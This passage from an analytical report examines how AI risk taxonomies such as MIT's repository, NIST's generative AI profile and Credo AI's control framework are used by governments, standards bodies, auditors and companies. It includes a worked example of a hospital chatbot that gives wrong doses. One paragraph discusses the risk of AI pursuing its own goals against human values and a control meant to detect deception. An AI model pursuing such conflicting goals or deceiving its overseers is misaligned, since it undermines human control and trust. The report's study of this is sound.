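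Survey participants need a numerical threshold so that they all estimate the same thing. A regulator may prefer an open-ended standard, because harm to elections or fundamental rights has no natural unit and because a company could argue that the expected damage fell just below a numerical limit. However, an open-ended standard leaves companies less certain about which risks they have to assess.

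Other official schemes have a different focus. According to Bengio and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and incidents, while South Korea's framework act on AI sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, comes closer to a taxonomy because it gives guidance on categorising and responding to risks. Under the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process, companies voluntarily report how they identify and reduce risks, and at least 20 developers have published reports.

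### Why do official texts keep their own categories?

Timing partly explains this. The report's interim edition appeared in May 2024, the same month that 16 AI developers committed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing serious risks. MIT released its repository three months later, too late to inform either. Laws take even longer to write, so lawmakers may have already made the main decisions about a law's structure by the time a 2024 taxonomy appeared.

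But the 2026 edition came out about 18 months after the repository, which left time to consider it, and the edition did change its headings, dropping six and adding one. Bengio's testimonial calls the repository a "valuable database", so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain why the edition didn't use its categories.

The political mandate is a better explanation. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refer to the Bletchley declaration, in which governments emphasised misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity. They also wanted to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel, not repeat it. As a result, they no longer have a section on bias, although more of the frameworks in MIT's repository mention unfair discrimination than any other subdomain. They evidently gave more weight to what governments had asked for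 than to how often a risk appears in the academic literature.

The taxonomies are also hard to use in legislation, because a law has to specify who must do what, and when, in terms that a court can apply. Many entries in the MIT database are too vague for this, and its subdomains overlap. If a statute set different duties for "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", a company could argue that its model belonged under the more lenient heading.

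The database also does not give the probability or severity of each risk, although both the EU AI Act and the 2025 edition of the report define risk in those terms. An official could use the database to check a draft law for omissions, but would need other evidence to decide which risks justified a legal duty.

This suggests that taxonomies are most useful to governments early on, when officials are still deciding which risks to consider. Such use is seldom recorded, because statutes have no reference lists and a civil servant who consults the database before writing a briefing has little reason to mention it. *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists raising awareness among the project's goals, and that effect is also hard to document.

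Personal contacts make hidden influence on governments more plausible. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, one of its advisers used to be a senior risk adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, and his work as a civil servant included briefings on advanced AI for senior officials. But the team may have learned as much from governments as governments have from the team.

Still, invisible influence should not count as evidence of uptake, because the claim would then be impossible to refute. Researchers could look for such influence through freedom-of-information requests, which could show whether briefing papers used the repository. They could also search official documents for MIT's more unusual phrases, such as "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". A ministry that used those words without a citation would very probably have taken them from the repository or from someone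 who had.

MIT's more recent work may suit governments better than the catalogue does. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* name two main difficulties for policymakers: deciding which risks to prioritise and working out who is best placed to reduce them. MIT surveyed experts about both, but published the results in June 2026, too late for either edition. If the next edition used the survey's ratings to decide which risks to emphasise and said so, that would clearly count as "consulted".

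## Have standards bodies, auditors and companies used them?

The best-documented business use of the MIT AI Risk Repository is at Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risk. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) describes the company's library of 50 risk scenarios, 11 of which have exactly the same names as MIT subdomains. No standards body seems to have published anything comparable. The clearest link between MIT and a standards body is that the MIT team took material from US government guidance.

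### NIST published its list first

NIST, the US standards agency, writes voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. In July 2024 it published AI 600-1, a profile that applies its general framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated errors, which would include giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

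MIT released its repository in August 2024, so NIST cannot have used it for the profile. NIST could have used older academic lists, such as those by Weidinger and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues later took 203 of the 831 safeguards in MIT's mitigation list from the profile, more than from any other document. MIT also added official US documents to its risk database in December 2024, probably including the profile. There is little sign that the repository has influenced NIST's later texts.

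Companies that sell compliance tools have good reason to start from the official text, since their customers may have to show that they follow it. Unified Compliance, which sells a library of common controls, has linked the profile to 121 controls it classes as mandated and 112 it classes as implied. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* likewise directs companies to NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and a list of ten security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

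### What the committees show in public

The two most important committees for formal AI standards are ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes international standards, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes European ones, including those intended to support the EU AI Act. Once the EU has formally recognised one of these supporting standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A risk category copied from an academic taxonomy into such a standard would therefore come close to the "binding" level of use.

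The main international standards were published before the MIT repository, so they could not have used it. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, both date from 2023. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mainly address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 has a short list of risk sources, such as complex environments, hardware problems and lack of transparency. This list is closer to a taxonomy of causes than to MIT's domains.

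There seems to be no public sign that either committee has used an academic taxonomy since then, but this is weak evidence that they haven't. Outsiders generally cannot read the working drafts, and most finished standards have to be bought. A delegate could have brought the MIT list to a meeting, or used it to check a draft for gaps, without leaving a public record.

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue to support standards, so it had a better chance than most of being used by standards bodies. Gipiškis also belongs to the AI Standards Lab. However, the traceable uses are academic. Saeri and colleagues took 83 safeguards from the catalogue, and Ziosi and colleagues, who include Gipiškis, cite it as a collection of controls. Neither use shows that a standards working group discussed it. The committees could settle this by publishing a list of the documents submitted to each group,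 without releasing their drafts.

A standard can also require a taxonomy without supplying one. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, does this through a mandatory control that companies must repeat every three months. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*, requires categories for harmful, out-of-scope and hallucinated outputs, among others. Companies must also document severity levels and examples that suit their industry. A hospital could start with MIT's subdomains, but it would have to add the severity levels itself.

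### Testimonials and published mappings

Most of the evidence about companies consists of testimonials, which record that someone found a taxonomy useful. Outsiders can check a published mapping and disagree with it, because it lists which category in one scheme corresponds to which category or control in another.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative quotes a vice president at Leidos, a US technology contractor, who calls the repository a "key anchor" in his work on AI governance. A lawyer at the software company Oracle recommends it for promoting literacy about AI risk. Both statements are believable, but neither identifies a document or decision that the repository changed. *Naming the unseen*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, presents the repository as a "meta-framework" that brings order to the field. The article shows that the profession has heard of the repository,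 but not that anyone has used it in a review.

The testimonial from Partnership on AI is more specific. Its head of AI safety governance says the repository lets the organization map real incidents to the repository's categories and track patterns. But MIT's own AI Incident Tracker already sorts incidents this way, and it is unclear from the testimonial whether Partnership on AI classifies incidents itself or uses MIT's results.

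IBM has its own taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas, and publishes open-source software for linking it to others. This may be the "open-source risk tooling" that the MIT AI Risk Initiative cites as an example of the repository's use. Linking to MIT's taxonomy is a weaker form of use than adopting it, because IBM can keep its own categories and record where they match MIT's. But anyone can inspect the links, which makes this use easier to verify than praise.

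MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, sorts chatbot hazards into categories and tests models for them. Here too, MIT appears to have borrowed from the other group rather than the reverse. Slattery and colleagues include a 2024 document by Vidgen among their sources, almost certainly the paper that introduced an early version of the consortium's safety benchmark. They coded its risks only as caused by AI and arising after deployment, which makes sense for a test of what chatbots say to users. One of the MIT team's advisers, Sean McGregor, leads work at MLCommons on testing AI agents. Ideas could easily pass between the two groups through him, but his involvement in both isn't evidence that MLCommons took any categories from MIT.

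The evidence that auditors use the taxonomies is weaker still. Slattery and colleagues suggest that auditors could structure an audit around MIT's seven domains and use individual entries to come up with test scenarios. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that auditors already build on its taxonomies, but none of its six testimonials comes from an audit firm. Auditors would also have to code risks consistently, and whether they can remains untested.

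### What Credo AI took, and what it added

Eisenberg and colleagues built their library of 50 scenarios from the MIT repository, NIST's risk framework and IBM's atlas. They sorted the scenarios into 15 types and, for each scenario, listed the sources that mention something similar. By a count of their appendix, they cite MIT for 29 scenarios, IBM for 19 and NIST for 14, and they cite more than one source for many of them.

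Fourteen scenarios cite no source. Two of these, "False or misleading information" and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", have the exact names of MIT subdomains. Adding them to the 36 scenarios that cite a source gives 38, the number that Eisenberg and colleagues say they derived from existing taxonomies, so these two missing citations look like an oversight. Another scenario shares the name "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" with an MIT subdomain, and the phrase is too unusual for the match to be a coincidence. Eisenberg and colleagues' use of the MIT taxonomy is clearly "adapted".

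More than half of the other 12 uncited scenarios are mainly about problems for the company using AI, such as lawsuits, maintenance costs and difficulty connecting a new system to old software. Eisenberg and colleagues found that academic lists covered harm to society well but often left out suppliers and daily operations. Their additions broaden what counts as a risk to include the company's own problems. For example, the MIT taxonomy treats a child's poisoning as a harm whether or not anyone sues, while Credo AI's library also has a scenario for the resulting civil liability.

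Credo AI sells the library as part of a product. The company explains in its documentation that the library replaced an older one, drawn from several sources, which had grown too large, repeated some risks and was uneven in its level of detail. MIT's full list of entries would have brought back the same problems, so it makes sense that Credo AI borrowed mostly from the 24 subdomains, a list short enough to choose from.

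Credo AI has since built a larger version of its framework. In a testimonial for MIT, Eisenberg describes more than 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls, and says that MIT's mitigation taxonomy influenced how the company organised its mappings. MIT's mitigation list already included all 42 controls from the company's earlier framework. Because each has borrowed from the other, agreement between them is not independent evidence that either has the right categories.

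### From a wrong dose to an auditor's file

A hospital that offers parents a chatbot might use Credo AI's framework to manage the risk of the chatbot recommending wrong doses. The table traces that risk from an academic report to the documents an auditor might request.

| Step | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk entry | False information about doses may lead users to harm themselves | The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues |
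| MIT subdomain | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | A plausible match, because the definition mentions medical emergencies |
| Credo AI scenario | Over- or under-reliance and unsafe use | Eisenberg and colleagues cite MIT, IBM and NIST for it |
| Control | CONTROL-009, which requires a system for documenting AI products | Eisenberg and colleagues publish this link |
| Evidence | A model card with the chatbot's intended uses and limits, records of its training data, and a description of its parts | Inferred from the control's description |

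The last step is an inference because the paper lists evidence for only one control, on who may access an AI system. For that control, an auditor would look for written policies, configuration files, authentication logs, access records and proof of regular reviews. The equivalent for the chatbot would be dated documents that name an owner and warn against using it to calculate doses. Ziosi and colleagues add that a risk register should record its scope and assumptions, how the organisation identified each risk, and what changed between versions, so an auditor could also ask which version of the MIT taxonomy the hospital had used.

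The hospital could produce all these documents while its chatbot was still giving parents ten times the right dose. Documentation reduces overreliance only if someone reads it and changes what they do. The framework lets several controls address the same risk, so CONTROL-009 is unlikely to be the only one for this scenario, and a control on human oversight would probably help more. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much any control reduces a risk, and that using the framework does not guarantee compliance. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards call for organisations to consider whether their controls work, but that evidence on controls for the most advanced systems is very limited.

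The choice of category also affects what the auditor checks. If the hospital had filed the wrong dose under "False or misleading information", the natural control would have been CONTROL-020, which covers fact-checking and how a system communicates uncertainty. The auditor would then have asked how often the chatbot's doses were correct, which is much closer to what a parent needs to know. Credo AI designed its scenarios to be mutually exclusive, but the wrong dose fits both this one and the one the hospital chose, and arguably a third, "Lack of adequate capabilities". A careful hospital would select all three and combine their controls.

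### Categories that are too broad to test

"Over- or under-reliance and unsafe use" combines two opposite failures. One parent may trust a wrong dose, while another may ignore correct advice to take a child to hospital. Stronger warnings would probably reduce the first problem and worsen the second, so no single score could show that the hospital had dealt with both.

To make the category testable, the hospital would have to specify whom to test, what task to give them and what result to measure. It could show 200 parents a wrong dose and count how many check the packet, then show another 200 a correct warning and count how many follow it. It would also have to decide in advance what result is good enough. Neither MIT's taxonomy nor Credo AI's library includes such a threshold.

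The problem is worse for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", a risk name that Credo AI took unchanged from MIT. Eisenberg and colleagues link this risk to CONTROL-037, which requires a company to check that a system's goals stay aligned with human values, watch for deception and examine the model's inner workings. Researchers are still working out how to do these things. An auditor could confirm that a company had a programme for them, but there is no accepted test of whether the programme had succeeded. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes compressed a very large undertaking into one control to keep the list short.

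A law can specify what to measure when a taxonomy term such as "unfair discrimination" does not. Eisenberg and colleagues map New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, to a general control on fairness testing. The law also requires a calculation of disparate impact, which compares how a tool treats different groups. If a tool selects 20% of women and 40% of men, for instance, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.5. An auditor can recalculate that figure from the hiring data.

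Even a broad list of risks can miss what a law requires. When Eisenberg and colleagues compared their controls with the Colorado AI Act, they found that none covered a company's duty to disclose discrimination it had discovered. They had derived the controls from risks, and this duty concerns what a company must do after something has gone wrong. They then added a 42nd control, on responding to incidents. Most of the framework's reviewers were the team's own colleagues, and no outside body had assessed whether a company that followed the framework would comply with the Act.

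### Are companies quicker to adopt a taxonomy?

A company can easily adopt a taxonomy and later drop it. Credo AI replaced its whole risk library in one software release, and MIT lets anyone reuse most of its work for free. Standards are harder to adopt and change, because a committee has to get its members to agree and companies then base their procedures and certificates on the text. A new category, like the subdomain MIT added in 2025, is a minor nuisance in a database but could be disruptive in a standard.

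This explains Credo AI's behaviour well, but not the other cases. NIST published its list of risks before MIT did, so a public body isn't always slower. IBM and MLCommons are both part of industry, yet they developed their own categories.

Whether an organisation uses these taxonomies seems to depend more on what it needs a list for than on whether it is a company. Credo AI serves customers in many industries and earns money by connecting risks to rules and controls, so a broad, free list saves it work. MLCommons needs hazards that it can turn into test questions, which rules out much of the MIT taxonomy. For example, questioning a chatbot would not reveal whether a few companies were gaining too much power.

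Formal standards often don't need a list of risks. Eisenberg and colleagues complain that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's general framework describe processes for a whole organisation and give too little help with particular uses of AI. But a process standard can require a company to identify its risks and let it choose which list to use. A certified hospital could then use MIT's subdomains every day even though the standard never mentions them. AIUC-1 fits this explanation because it requires companies to document their own categories. NIST's generative AI profile fits it less well because it contains both a list of risks and suggested actions.

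The apparent difference may also come partly from publicity. Credo AI benefits from telling customers that it builds on MIT research, while a standards committee member gains little by saying where an idea came from. Only one company has clearly published how it adapted the taxonomy, which is too little evidence to conclude that companies in general adopt such lists more readily than standards bodies do. The bibliographies of the European standards for the AI Act should provide better evidence, because the committees started early enough to choose their own categories but will have had time to see MIT's before they finish.
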